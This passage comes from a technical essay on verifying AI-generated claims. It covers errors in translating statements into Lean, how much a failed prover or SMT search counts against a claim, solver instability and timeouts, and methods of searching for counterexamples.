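| Translation | Semantic | 103 | the formalizer overlooks how Lean represents something, such as natural numbers starting at 0 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | the formalizer drops a hypothesis or uses the wrong quantifier |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | the source relies on a condition that experts take for granted |
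| Source | Reporting | 15 | the statement changes as people repeat it, often through typos |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | the source contains a genuine mathematical error |

About 87 percent of the fixes are at the translation level. One of them concerns groups of polynomial growth. Roughly, a group has this property if the number of elements within n steps of the identity is at most C × nᵈ for some constants C and d. For the integers, with steps of +1 and −1, that number is 2n + 1, which is at most 3n for every n ≥ 1. The first formal version also required the bound to hold at n = 0, where the count is 1 but C × nᵈ is 0 for any C and any positive d. Taking d = 0 makes the bound a constant, which 2n + 1 eventually exceeds. The integers, a standard example of polynomial growth, therefore failed the definition until someone added the condition "n > 0".

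One problem on the mathematician Ben Green's list asks about sets of numbers up to N. Green meant N to be sufficiently large but left this implicit, and the formal version covered every N from 1 upward. A counterexample at a small N would have refuted the formal version and left Green's question open.

The source level has to be read differently when the source is an AI system's answer. If the answer is false as worded, translating it faithfully and refuting the translation gives the right verdict. The underspecified level is harder because the translator has to choose which unstated conditions to add. Adding too few may get a reasonable answer refuted, while adding too many may turn a wrong answer into a true statement.

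The 291 fixes include only the mistakes that someone noticed, so they don't give an error rate. An audit of 100 statements, drawn at random from those that are not open problems, found 14 unfaithful ones and may have missed others. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty. Three were weaker than the original. The other four were impossible to prove as written, so a prover that failed on one of them would have been correct, even though the original theorem was true.

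### Using provers to find bad statements

The maintainers use provers to look for mistranslations. AlphaProof, an automated prover from Google DeepMind, runs on new submissions and regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the collection. When it succeeds, people inspect the result and usually find a mistranslation. If a program settles a famous open problem in a few minutes, it makes sense to first suspect that the problem was mistranslated.

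One such result revealed that a problem's wording had changed between papers. In 1968 Paul Erdős and András Hajnal asked about certain infinite graphs whose smaller parts need at most a given number of colours. Erdős left out "at most" in a paper published the next year, and a draft formal version repeated the omission. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to that draft, which helped show what the question should have been.

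A proof of a flawed formal statement can still be useful. The formal version of another Erdős problem, number 124, contained an unintended extra hypothesis. The prover Aristotle found a proof that never used this hypothesis, so the proof also holds without it. A pipeline can check for this only if it saves the proof itself, not just the result.

The maintainers also test definitions against known facts, and the collection includes 2,144 such test statements. For polynomials with odd coefficients, a suitable test would be to prove that x + 1 is one. That proof is impossible with the faulty definition, so the test would have revealed the error before anyone used the definition in a conjecture.

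### Three false statements in AI4SLT

A great deal of effort can go into trying to prove a false statement before anyone suspects it. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalized a large part of statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model trained on a sample will perform on new data. People designed the proof strategies, and AI agents wrote most of the Lean proofs over about 500 hours of supervised work. Three of the formal statements the agents tried to prove were false, although they had passed several rounds of the AI's own review.

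The first was a bound involving N(ε), the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a set. The bound required a limit on how much N(ε) could grow when ε was halved, but the hypotheses guaranteed only that N(ε) was finite. For example, if a set has 1,000 points, each at distance 1 from all the others, one ball of radius 1 covers the set, but covering it with balls of radius ½ takes 1,000.

The second was an either/or statement in which neither alternative held for some parameter values. The third bounded the area under a curve from above by a rectangle as high as the curve's left end. That bound holds if the curve only falls, but this curve could also rise. For x(1 − x) between 0 and 1, the rectangle has height 0, while the area under the curve is 1/6.

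In each case the agent kept returning a file that contained "sorry" and proposed increasingly drastic changes to the structure of the proof. Nobody discovered that the statements were false until a person built explicit counterexamples. The researchers recommend that a person review every statement before the agents try to prove it, and that someone look for counterexamples to any nontrivial inequality. They also advise rechecking the statement, as well as the proof, if an agent keeps reporting "sorry".

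Repeated failure has other causes too. An agent in the same project kept reporting "sorry" on a true theorem, an extension of the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality. The researchers rewrote its instructions three times. The last version explained how to handle a function that takes negative values, and with it the agent succeeded on its first attempt. A persistent "sorry" is a good reason to re-examine the statement, but it does not show that the statement is wrong.

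### Testing whether the meaning survived

A pipeline cannot rely on experts to compare every formal statement with its source, so developers have tried to automate the comparison. Some errors are easy for a program to find. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers that search for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, and that flag risky operations. For example, one checker tries to prove that the divisor in a division cannot be zero, and issues a warning if it fails. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, the checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with machine-checked evidence of a defect, though some defects recur in several versions of the same benchmark. The checkers cannot determine whether a harmless-looking statement is about the right subject.

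If a trusted formal statement exists, a prover can try to show that the new one is equivalent to it. A method called BEq looks for a proof in each direction. Any two theorems imply each other, even unrelated ones, so BEq also requires each proof to use the statement it starts from. In *Beyond Compilation*, BEq certified 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations as equivalent and left the other 70 undecided when its attempts ran out. But a pipeline that checks a new claim usually has no trusted formal statement to compare with.

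Most pipelines therefore ask a language model to compare the two texts, as HERMES does. Hirtz and colleagues have a model look for missing, wrong and extra components. Wang and colleagues go further and calculate a score

S = √(P × C) × H,

where P measures how well the formal statement preserves the premises, C does the same for the conclusion, and H is an overall score for matters such as the direction of an implication. Each runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the statement about the bill has two premises, that n is a whole number and that n is positive, and the translator drops the second. Then P is 0.5, and even with full marks for everything else the score falls to about 0.71. The system also sets minimum scores for critical parts, so that a good average cannot rescue a statement that proves the converse of the claim.

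In *Beyond Compilation*, two models from different companies grade each translation, and both must give it at least 9 out of 10. The paper compares this test with LeanScorer, an earlier automatic test, on the same translations.

| Test | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | majority of three reviewers, 59 outputs | 91.5% |
| LeanScorer | the same 59 outputs | 76.3% |
| SAGE's test | existing labels, 3,752 statements | 88.8% |
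| SAGE's test | existing labels, 859 statements | 85.7% |
| SAGE's test | three annotators, 45 deliberately difficult drafts | 71.1% |
| FaithSieve's test | two experts, 135 statements | 83.0% |

A weak test can still agree with experts often if most of the translations are good. The experts judged 115 of FaithSieve's 135 statements faithful, so a test that accepted everything would have agreed with them 85.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than the actual test did. The actual test passed 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements. Among the 59 outputs that the two judges graded, six compiled and were unfaithful, and the judges passed two of those. These numbers are small, but they give little reason to treat a pass as a guarantee.

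When a translator rarely makes mistakes, even a fairly accurate judge may reject more good translations than bad ones. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and accepted 83 percent for each. A review of its 54 rejections found four translation errors, and most of the other rejections were the judge's own mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly assessing its own work. If a pipeline rejects a claim because the judge wrongly rejected its translation, it makes a second error.

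### Labels for steps without a formal statement

Systems that check informal proofs step by step need a label for the steps they could not translate. FaithSieve gives each inference one of three labels: passed, refuted or inconclusive. "Passed" requires a proof of a statement that has cleared the test of meaning, and "refuted" requires a proof of its negation or a verified counterexample. A separate calculator handles simple arithmetic. In one refuted step, a solution claimed that X² + 7 is the sum of the squares of X² + 2, −1, −1 and −1. At X = 1 the two sides are 8 and 12, and Lean confirmed that the claim was false.

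FaithSieve counts a failed translation or a timeout as inconclusive and records which occurred. It usually tries to prove inferences that look right and refute those that look wrong, so an inconclusive result may mean that it tried only one of the two. If no step has reliable evidence against it, a language model makes the final decision based on everything the system has collected.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs, of which 153 were correct. When they asked GPT-5.4 alone to judge the proofs, it wrongly flagged 33 of the correct ones. FaithSieve, using the same model, wrongly flagged 14. Each method missed eight of the 197 incorrect proofs. The test of meaning seems to matter, although it did poorly in the experts' audit. With it, FaithSieve gave exactly the right verdict on 81.4 percent of the proofs, which for an incorrect proof means finding the first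 wrong step. When the researchers disabled or loosened the test, this fell to 70.9 percent, slightly below GPT-5.4's 72.3 percent on its own.

Safe has four labels: no verification required, failed formalization, formalized and proved, and formalized but not proved. It has no label for a refuted step, so a false step that it formalizes ends up as "formalized but not proved". Liu and colleagues note that a correct step can get the same label, either because the translator turned it into a false statement or because the prover ran out of attempts on a true one. With up to 16 attempts per statement, their prover proved 81.2 percent of 30,809 statements that Safe had generated from a model's solutions. The remaining 5,800 or so include all three cases, which the label does not distinguish.

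Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate from the whole sequence of labels whether a solution is correct, so a single step without a proof does not rule the solution out. On 500 competition problems, they used these estimates to choose among five solutions by Llama 3.1. The chosen solution was correct 55.1 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent for a majority vote. The labels therefore provide some statistical evidence about whether a whole solution is correct, even though none of them establishes that a particular step is false.

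## What a failed proof search shows

Even when a formal statement matches the claim exactly, the prover may not find a proof. How strongly that counts against the claim depends on how often the prover succeeds on true claims of the same kind. A failure is good evidence that the claim is false if the prover proves 99 percent of such true claims, but almost no evidence if it proves only 10 percent.

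### How a search ends

An SMT solver often proves properties of programs that AI systems write. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through a function that reads a list of numbers and keeps an upper bound on those it has read. The developer wants a proof that the bound still holds after each step. The solver assumes the opposite, that some number read so far exceeds the new bound, and splits this into two cases. If the number came earlier in the list, the old bound already covered it. If it is the number just read, the function has raised the bound where necessary. Both cases are contradictory, so the solver returns "unsat".

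The assumption about the old bound covers every earlier position, so the solver has to choose which positions to apply it to. It typically does this by matching patterns, applying the assumption to position j only after the expression "the number at position j" appears in the problem. If that expression never appears for the position the proof needs, the solver can run out of things to try and return "unknown", perhaps within a second. If each application creates new expressions that match the pattern, the solver may continue until its time runs out.

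A language model searches differently. In one set of tests in *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a whole proof, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, reports any errors. The model then revises the proof and tries again, with up to ten checks per run and three runs per task. If all thirty attempts fail, those thirty proofs were wrong, but a correct one may still exist.

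Some searches end because the model declares the statement false or unprovable. Strelbytska and colleagues describe a case involving a protocol in which computers elect a leader for each numbered term. The claim was that no two computers ever lead in the same term. The model refused to prove it and supplied a ten-step run that ended with two leaders. A second model retraced the run and found that the protocol didn't allow its first step, and the first model then proved the claim in one more round. (The proof also exposed a defect in the protocol. As written, it could never elect anyone in a group of two or more, so it could never have two leaders.)

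Such judgements still carry some information. In *VERITAS*, Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked each of two models to estimate the chance that further search would prove a theorem after five attempts had failed. The search later proved 3 of the 52 theorems rated below 10 percent and 60 of the 84 rated higher. The low-rated theorems received a smaller budget, but other methods that spent their full budget on them did no better. A low estimate can mean that the statement is false or that its proof is hard, so a pipeline can use it to allocate time but should not record it as a refutation. The models also marked 21 theorems as false as stated, but the search later proved one of them.

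A crash during a proof search is not evidence about whether the claim is true. Strelbytska and colleagues also gave 500 translated claims to a longer-running agent, which left eight unproven. Four of those runs used up their budget, and the other four stopped because of an error at the company serving the model. When the researchers reran the four interrupted runs with the same settings, the agent proved all four claims in one round.

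### How far a failure should lower belief

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 claims are true and that a prover finds proofs for 90 percent of the true ones. It proves 720 and fails to prove the other 80. The 200 false claims also remain unproven, because a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement. Of the 280 unproven claims, 200 (about 71 percent) are false.

In general, let p be the probability that a claim is true before the search, and let s be the share of true claims like it that the prover proves. Then

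P(false | no proof) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − s)).

If a claim is true with probability p = 0.8 and the prover finds a proof of a true claim with probability s, a failed search raises the probability that the claim is false from 0.20 to about 0.22 for s = 0.1, 0.71 for s = 0.9 and 0.96 for s = 0.99. A failed search by the weakest of these provers is therefore very little evidence that the claim is false.

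Now suppose that a counterexample search has also failed, and that it finds counterexamples for a share r of the false claims. Only a share 1 − r of the false claims survives, so the formula becomes

P(false | no proof, no counterexample) = (1 − p)(1 − r) / ((1 − p)(1 − r) + p(1 − s)).

This doesn't require the two searches to fail independently. On a true claim only the prover can succeed, and on a false claim only the counterexample search can. With p = 0.8, the probability that an undecided claim is false is as follows:

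| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| s = 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| s = 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

When r equals s, the probability stays at 0.20. When the counterexample search is stronger than the proof search, an undecided claim is more likely to be true than it was before the searches, so rejecting it goes against the evidence they produced.

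The formula also shows how strong a prover must be before its failure makes a claim more likely false than true. Without a counterexample search, s must exceed (2p − 1)/p, which is 0.75 for p = 0.8 and about 0.95 for p = 0.95. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, it therefore takes a stronger prover to justify rejecting every claim it cannot prove.

### Measuring the success rate on similar claims

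The value of s depends on the prover, the time limit and the kind of claim. Shah and colleagues ran several solvers on queries from programs that people had already verified, so a solver that gave no proof had failed on a true claim. On 4,086 queries from Verus projects, the solver cvc5 succeeded on 60.7 percent within one second, 90.5 percent within ten and 95.3 percent within sixty.

The kind of claim can matter even more. Two of the projects, vWasm and DICE*, use the same verification language, F*. Within a minute, cvc5 succeeded on 96.4 percent of queries from vWasm, which concerns the sandboxing of untrusted code, but on only 9.0 percent of those from DICE*, which concerns secure start-up and produces very large queries. Language models' success rates also vary with the kind of claim. Strelbytska and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 three runs at each task in two benchmarks, one of short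 functions and one of properties of whole systems. The last column below applies the formula with p = 0.8 and no counterexample search.

| Prover | Claims | s | P(false given no proof) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 | vWasm queries | 0.964 | 0.87 |
| cvc5 | DICE* queries | 0.090 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | short functions | 0.747 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | whole systems | 0.175 | 0.23 |

Suppose a pipeline measures cvc5's success rate on claims like those from vWasm and then receives 1,000 claims like those from DICE*, of which 800 are true. The solver proves 72 and leaves 928 unproven. The pipeline calculates that each unproven claim has an 87 percent chance of being false and rejects them all, although 728 of them are true.

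Test sets can also overstate s because of how people collect them. In the same experiments, Z3 solved 99.8 percent of the Verus queries within a minute. Shah and colleagues point out that this was almost guaranteed, because the developers had used Z3 to verify those projects and would have rewritten any query it could not solve. With s = 0.998, a claim that Z3 failed to prove would be 99 percent likely to be false. If Z3 could prove only 60 percent of the true claims in newly generated code, that likelihood would be only 38 percent.

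A better test set would contain claims that the pipeline's own translator produced and that people know to be true without relying on the prover's success. Even this set would probably overstate s somewhat, because it leaves out true claims that nobody has established.

### Timeouts that depend on accidents of form

The success rate is an average, and whether a solver finishes on a particular claim can depend on details that don't affect the claim's meaning. For example, "p < q and q > 3" is just "x > 3 and y < x" with the variables renamed and the two facts swapped, but a solver may take much longer on one than on the other. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues explain in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) that a solver typically breaks ties between equally promising cases by the order in which the facts appear. A different early choice can make the search exponentially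 longer.

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) began the systematic measurement of this effect in *Mariposa*. They took 17,043 queries from verification projects, generated more than three million equivalent variants, and compared the solver's results across the variants of each query. Running the variants took about 578 days of processor time.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, applied a similar method to about 60,000 reordered queries. They gave the variables standard names, so only the order of the facts changed, and ran cvc5 and Z3 for up to twenty minutes on each version. The original queries came from three sources:

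- **Bounded model checking** tests whether a program can reach an error state, using a finite model of the program.
- **Symbolic execution** describes a program's behaviour with formulas, so that a solver can look for inputs that cause an error.
- **Competition queries** came from the 2025 competition for SMT solvers.

They took a random sample and a "hard" sample from each source. In the hard sample, at least one of the two solvers had timed out on each original query.

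When a solver finished on every version of a query, Evans and colleagues called the query unstable if the standard deviation of the running times was at least as large as their mean, with 95 percent confidence. Suppose nine versions take 1 second and a tenth takes 91 seconds. The mean is 10 seconds and the standard deviation is 27, so the ratio is 2.7, above the threshold of 1. When some versions timed out, they called the query unsolvable if fewer than 5 percent finished, stable if more than 95 percent did, and unstable in between, again with a statistical test.

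| Source | Solver | Unstable, hard sample | Unstable, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | cvc5 | 9% | 6% |
| Bounded model checking | Z3 | 29% | 8% |
| Symbolic execution | cvc5 | 7% | 9% |
| Symbolic execution | Z3 | 1% | 0% |
| Competition | cvc5 | 12% | 6% |
| Competition | Z3 | 14% | 5% |

Most queries were not unstable by this definition, so reordering the facts would usually not change the outcome. But the claims a pipeline leaves undecided tend to be hard ones. Among queries that a solver finished in every order, Evans and colleagues found that slower queries varied more. In some cases the original query took nearly sixteen minutes and an equivalent version took almost no time. If a pipeline had a ten-minute limit, whether it accepted such a claim would depend on the order of the facts.

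Irrelevant facts are another cause. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (2024), Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78 percent of the instability in existing sets of verification queries to material the proof doesn't need. A new version of a solver can also make a proof fail without changing whether the claim is true. Shah and colleagues report that when Verus moved from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0, proofs stopped working in its standard library, its tests and six other projects.

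Researchers disagree about how much of this instability is avoidable. Amrollahi and colleagues see some link between instability and computational complexity, because the underlying problems are so hard. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, suspect that much of the instability users see comes from engineering problems that solver developers could fix. If they are right, future timeouts will be better evidence than current ones.

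### Timeouts on correct statements

An experiment with program loops shows what timeouts can conceal. A loop invariant is a condition that holds each time a loop begins another pass, and a verifier often needs one to prove anything about the loop. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models to propose invariants. The program verifier UAutomizer then checked whether each invariant was correct and, separately, whether it was enough to prove the target claim about the program.

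Most failures were timeouts, and Wei and colleagues examined 50 of them by hand. Only seven of the proposed invariants were wrong. Another 19 repeated the target claim and four nearly did, so they were correct but didn't make the verifier's problem easier. Nine were correct but too weak to help, such as simple bounds on a variable, and five were strong invariants on which the verifier still ran out of time. In the remaining six cases, the invariant was correct and the target claim was false.

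A pipeline that recorded each timeout as a wrong invariant would therefore have been wrong 43 times out of 50. The sample doesn't give a general error rate for timeouts, because it comes from one verifier, whose time limit for checking an invariant was only 1.2 times the time it had needed for the original program.

One of the invariants that timed out was c = y. Both variables start at 0 and each pass through the loop adds 1 to both, so a person can see immediately that they are always equal. The loop runs at most five times, and the program's only input is a whole number from 0 to 5, so running the program six times, once for each input, would have checked every case. The program also contains a formula with sixth powers, which may have slowed the verifier even though the equality doesn't depend on it.

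### Failures without a timeout

More solver time would not have prevented the failures that Strelbytska and colleagues studied. They translated descriptions of real software systems from TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave, into Verus. Eleven language models then tried to prove 40 properties, each in two translations. At least two models completed every task, so all the claims were provable as stated.

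The researchers classified the final attempt of every run on tasks that a model never solved. There were 1,989 such runs, including those on a third benchmark of short functions. None ended because the solver reached its time or resource limit. On the two sets of system properties, 99 percent of these runs used all ten checks.

| Problem in the final attempt | First translation | Second translation |
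|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 44% | 47% |
| Name of something that does not exist | 13% | 10% |
| Missing or invalid pattern for a "for every" rule | 13% | 15% |
| Wrong type or mode | 4% | 6% |
| A step that Verus could not verify | 24% | 21% |

Syntax errors and invented names account for 57 percent of the failures in each translation. In those attempts, Verus rejected the text before checking the argument. When Verus did check the argument and found a step that didn't hold, this showed only that the proof failed, not that the claim was false.

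The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, proved none of the 40 properties in either translation, so its s was 0 and, under the formula, its failures should not change anyone's belief. Claude Opus 5 proved all 40 in every run. Its s was therefore 1 on these tasks, and a failure on a similar task would be strong evidence of a false claim or a crash. Strelbytska and colleagues nevertheless list as a limitation that their system cannot reliably distinguish false statements from true ones that are too hard to prove.

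### What a rejected proof contains

A pass/fail result also doesn't show how close a proof came to succeeding. Acharya and colleagues tested VERITAS on 244 competition problems, first giving a model five attempts at each. Claude Haiku 5.5 proved 175, leaving 69. VERITAS then searched for proofs of those 69 using everything Lean had reported about the failed attempts, and found 37. Across all their experiments with this model, the researchers proved 44 of the 69. With GPT-6 Luna, they proved 67 of the 95 left after five attempts. If every theorem left unproved after five attempts had been rejected as false, at least 64 percent of the rejections with Haiku and at least 71 percent with Luna would have been wrong.

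One problem asks for a proof that any whole number greater than 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. In all five attempts, Haiku assumed that the number was less than 64, wrote it as x² and as t³, and showed that x was less than 8. It then tried to show that t was less than 4, and each time Lean's automated arithmetic failed. The step is correct, since 4³ is 64. VERITAS kept the part of the proof that Lean had accepted, and the model completed the proof by supplying this argument for the missing step.

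VERITAS found 10 of Haiku's 37 later proofs, and 17 of Luna's 53, without new output from the model, by applying standard automated tactics where rejected attempts had stopped. Over the whole search, 7 of Haiku's later proofs and 21 of Luna's came from replacing a single step in this way. A pipeline that records only that an attempt was rejected has to find all its correct steps again.

Lean's error messages were useful in themselves. When Acharya and colleagues hid the rejected attempts and their errors from the model, the search proved four fewer theorems with Haiku and five fewer with Luna.

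### Which retries recover a proof

The useful retry depends on why the search failed. These experiments measured several kinds on different problems, so the rates are not directly comparable.

| Retry | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the facts | hard symbolic-execution queries, cvc5 | finished on 12% of versions |
| Using another solver | the same queries, Z3 | finished on 99% of versions |
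| Adding an intermediate goal | 47 programs that UAutomizer could not settle in ten minutes | settled 24 |
| Extending 500 seconds to 1,200 | 156 unsettled programs | settled 51 |
| Extending 1,200 seconds to 1,800 | the remaining 105 | settled 2 |
| Four more attempts by a model | 108 theorems Haiku failed to prove once | proved 39 |
| Searching from Lean's errors | 69 theorems Haiku failed to prove in five attempts | proved 37 |

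**Reordering** helps when a query is unstable. If a solver finishes on a third of the possible orders, trying five random ones gives it about an 87 percent chance of finishing at least once. If it finishes on none of them, reordering does not help. Amrollahi and colleagues instead put the facts into a standard order before solving. This reduced the variation between versions in every group of queries they tested, but average performance stayed about the same. For cvc5 on one group, the measure of variation fell from 286 to 4, while the average score changed by about 0.1 percent. A standard order makes a timeout easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make the timeout stronger evidence that the claim is false.

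**A second solver** can recover much of what the first one misses, although the 99 percent in the table overstates Z3's advantage. Evans and colleagues chose these queries because at least one solver had timed out on them, and Z3's high success rate implies that this solver was nearly always cvc5. The results from Shah and colleagues also favour Z3, since the queries came from projects developed with it. The gain will probably be smaller on claims not tailored to either solver.

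**Splitting the goal** depends on finding a useful intermediate step. Wei and colleagues had GPT-5.2 propose one invariant per program, which settled 24 programs that UAutomizer could not settle alone. But in 23 of the 50 timeouts they examined, the proposal was the same as the target claim or nearly the same. Acharya and colleagues had a model draft a chain of smaller goals without seeing any of Lean's errors. This method proved only 2 of the 69 theorems that Haiku had left unproved and 4 of the 95 that Luna had left unproved.

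Running a proof search for longer gives diminishing returns. In the Quokka experiment, an extra 700 seconds settled about a third of the remaining programs, while the next 600 settled about 2 percent. A pipeline could measure how many of its own claims are settled as search time increases, and change methods when more time settles few additional claims.

Repeated attempts by one model tend to fail on the same claims. GPT-5.6-terra succeeded in 52.5 percent of its individual runs on the second translation of the system properties. If the runs had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, three runs would have solved about 89 percent of the tasks, but they solved 75 percent. With p = 0.8, assuming independence gives a 70 percent chance that a claim is false after three runs fail to prove it, whereas the measured rate gives 50 percent. The success rate used in the formula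 should therefore be measured over the whole sequence of retries.

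## Searching for counterexamples

When a proof search fails, a counterexample can still show that the claim is false, because one failing case refutes a statement about every case. If a search finds no counterexample, the claim may still be false, because each search method can find only some counterexamples.

### Random testing

The simplest method is to test the claim on many cases. QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced in 2000 for the programming language Haskell, takes a property that a program can evaluate and a way to generate random inputs. By default it runs 100 tests, starting with small inputs. If a test fails, QuickCheck looks for a simpler input that also fails.

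A Lean tool called "plausible" searches for counterexamples to formal statements. It needs a way to generate a value for each variable and a way to decide whether the statement holds for those values. It can therefore test the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n, but not the claim that every continuous function has some property, because it cannot check a random function at every point.

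Testing n² + n + 41 in order from 0 refutes statement B on the forty-first attempt. Random sampling is usually faster. Of the values of n from 0 to 99, 14 give a number that is not prime, so sampling from that range takes about seven attempts on average. From 0 to 999 the share is about 42 percent, and two or three attempts are usually enough. But sampling from 0 to 39 would never find a counterexample, because every value in that range gives a prime.

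For statement C, that n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 never share a factor greater than 1, no feasible amount of sampling is likely to find a counterexample. The first counterexample has 52 digits, so a sample of numbers with up to 51 digits cannot include it. Over a much wider range, about one n in 8.9 × 10⁵¹ is a counterexample. A computer that drew a billion numbers a second from that range for the age of the universe would have a chance of about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ of finding one.

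Random testing also works poorly when few inputs meet a claim's condition. For example, a claim about numbers greater than 10 that are both squares and cubes applies to only nine of the numbers up to a million. Almost every random number fails the condition and so doesn't test the claim. A tool has to count these discarded cases separately from the passes.

### The rule of three

Suppose N independent random tests all pass, and let f be the probability that a random test fails. The probability of N passes in a row is (1 − f)ᴺ, which equals 5 percent when f is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If f were higher than 3/N, all N tests would pass less than 5 percent of the time, so statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/N.

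After N passes, the bound on the failure rate is 3/N, so 3,000 passes give a bound of one failure in 1,000. This is useful to someone who will run the program on inputs like the ones in the test and can tolerate a rare failure. It does not establish that the program always works, because that requires a failure rate of exactly zero and 3/N is above zero for every N.

If C passed ten million random tests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3 in 10 million. That bound would be correct, since the true rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵², but C would still be false. Lowering the bound to the true rate would take about 2.7 × 10⁵² passes.

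The bound also applies only to the range and probabilities used in the test. If every draw for B came from 0 to 39, the failure rate on that range would be zero. The rule requires random draws, so it does not apply to the reader who tested C for every n up to 10,000,000 in order. That test proved the claim for those values but gave no bound for larger ones.

### Calculating the counterexample to C

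Algebra gives the counterexample to C without trying values of n. A smaller, related pair from the competition problem, n² + 3 and (n + 1)² + 3, shows how. The only common factor above 1 they can have is 13. If 13 divides both, it also divides their difference, 2n + 1, and so it divides 2n + 1 − 13, which is 2(n − 6). The first counterexample for this pair is therefore n = 6.

For C, a computer first combines the two polynomials so that n cancels, which leaves the 52-digit prime. It then subtracts multiples of one polynomial from the other, keeping only remainders after division by that prime, until a single factor n − a is left. The number a is the counterexample. All of this takes an ordinary laptop well under a second.

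A search that learns from near misses would not have found this counterexample. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe systems that build a graph one edge at a time and receive a larger reward the more the graph violates a conjectured inequality, so they can improve gradually. In C, the greatest common factor is 1 for every n before the first counterexample, where it has 52 digits, so no value of n is a better guess than another.

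### Finite models and solvers

A finite model finder looks for a small situation in which the claim fails. For the earlier claim "If everyone has someone who trusts them, then someone trusts everyone", two people are enough. Each of the four possible facts of the form "x trusts y" can be true or false, so there are 16 situations. The claim fails in two of them, when each person trusts only themselves and when each trusts only the other.

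Nitpick, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, automates the search for counterexamples. It takes a formal statement, chooses a size for each set the statement mentions (from 1 to 10 by default), and translates the statement into a propositional formula. A solver then looks for truth values that make the claim fail. The solver does not need to list every case, which would be impractical because a single binary relation on ten people can be defined in 2¹⁰⁰ ways.

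The method fails when every counterexample is larger than the chosen sizes or infinite. For example, a one-to-one function from a set to itself can fail to be onto only if the set is infinite. The method also handles arithmetic with large numbers poorly. A model finder that represents only the numbers up to 100 cannot refute B, because it cannot represent 1,681.

An SMT solver handles such arithmetic directly. To refute B, it looks for whole numbers n, a and b, with a and b greater than 1, such that n² + n + 41 = a × b. One solution is n = 41, a = 41 and b = 43. To refute C, the solver would have to find a 52-digit n and a common factor of the same length in equations with seventeenth powers. It would almost certainly time out, since leading solvers ran out of time on a sum of three cubes with two-digit solutions.

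### Spurious counterexamples

A solver returns values that satisfy the formula it received, but that formula may leave out facts about the real problem. A counterexample that depends on such an omission is spurious.

Suppose a program sets i to 0 and then repeatedly adds 2 as long as i is less than 10. The claim is that i never equals 7. A verifier often checks a loop one pass at a time, so it uses the solver to look for a value of i that is not 7 before a pass but is 7 after it. The solver returns i = 5, which satisfies the formula because 5 is less than 10 and 5 + 2 is 7. But the real program never reaches 5, because i only takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the formula left out the fact that i is always even.

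Developers deliberately leave out facts like this because a formula describing every possible run of a long program would be too large to solve. They may also give a function a name but no definition, which lets the solver assign it impossible values. Nitpick has a similar problem with infinite sets such as the whole numbers. It can represent only part of them, and it labels some of its results "potentially spurious".

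The remedy is to test the proposed case against the original claim. Here the verifier could run the program and confirm that i never reaches 5. It could then add "i is even" to the formula and rerun the solver, which would return "unsat" because adding 2 to an even number never gives 7. If the pipeline cannot replay a case, it should leave the claim undecided. A mistranslation can also produce a false counterexample, but replaying the case on the formal statement would not reveal the problem, because the statement itself is wrong.

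### Proving the negation

Some false claims, such as a false claim that a certain kind of number exists, have no single counterexample for a program to find, so a prover has to prove the negation. In Lean, disproving a statement means deriving a contradiction from it, as Tan explains in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026).

Ramaekers's conjecture shows why one case may not be enough. It concerns lists of whole numbers that add up to 0, such as 1, 8 and −9. No two numbers in a list may share a factor greater than 1, and no smaller group of them may add up to 0. The quality of a list is

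log(largest absolute value) / log(product of the distinct primes that divide the numbers).

The list 1, 8, −9 has quality log 9 / log 6, or about 1.23. The conjecture implies that, for lists of a given length, only finitely many have a quality above any fixed bound greater than 1. No single list, including this one, is therefore a counterexample. A disproof requires infinitely many lists of the same length whose quality is above one such bound.

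Hölzl, Kleine and Stephan found such a disproof. When Tan checked it in Lean, the written argument turned out to have many errors and omissions, all of which Tan repaired. A proof of a negation can contain the same mistakes as any other proof, so a pipeline should not treat "refuted" as settled until a checker has accepted the argument.

### Training models to find counterexamples

A language model can guess a counterexample by reasoning in ordinary language and then write a formal proof that the claim fails there. For B, it might try n = 41, because 41 then divides every term of n² + n + 41. Lean rejects the proof if the guess is wrong.

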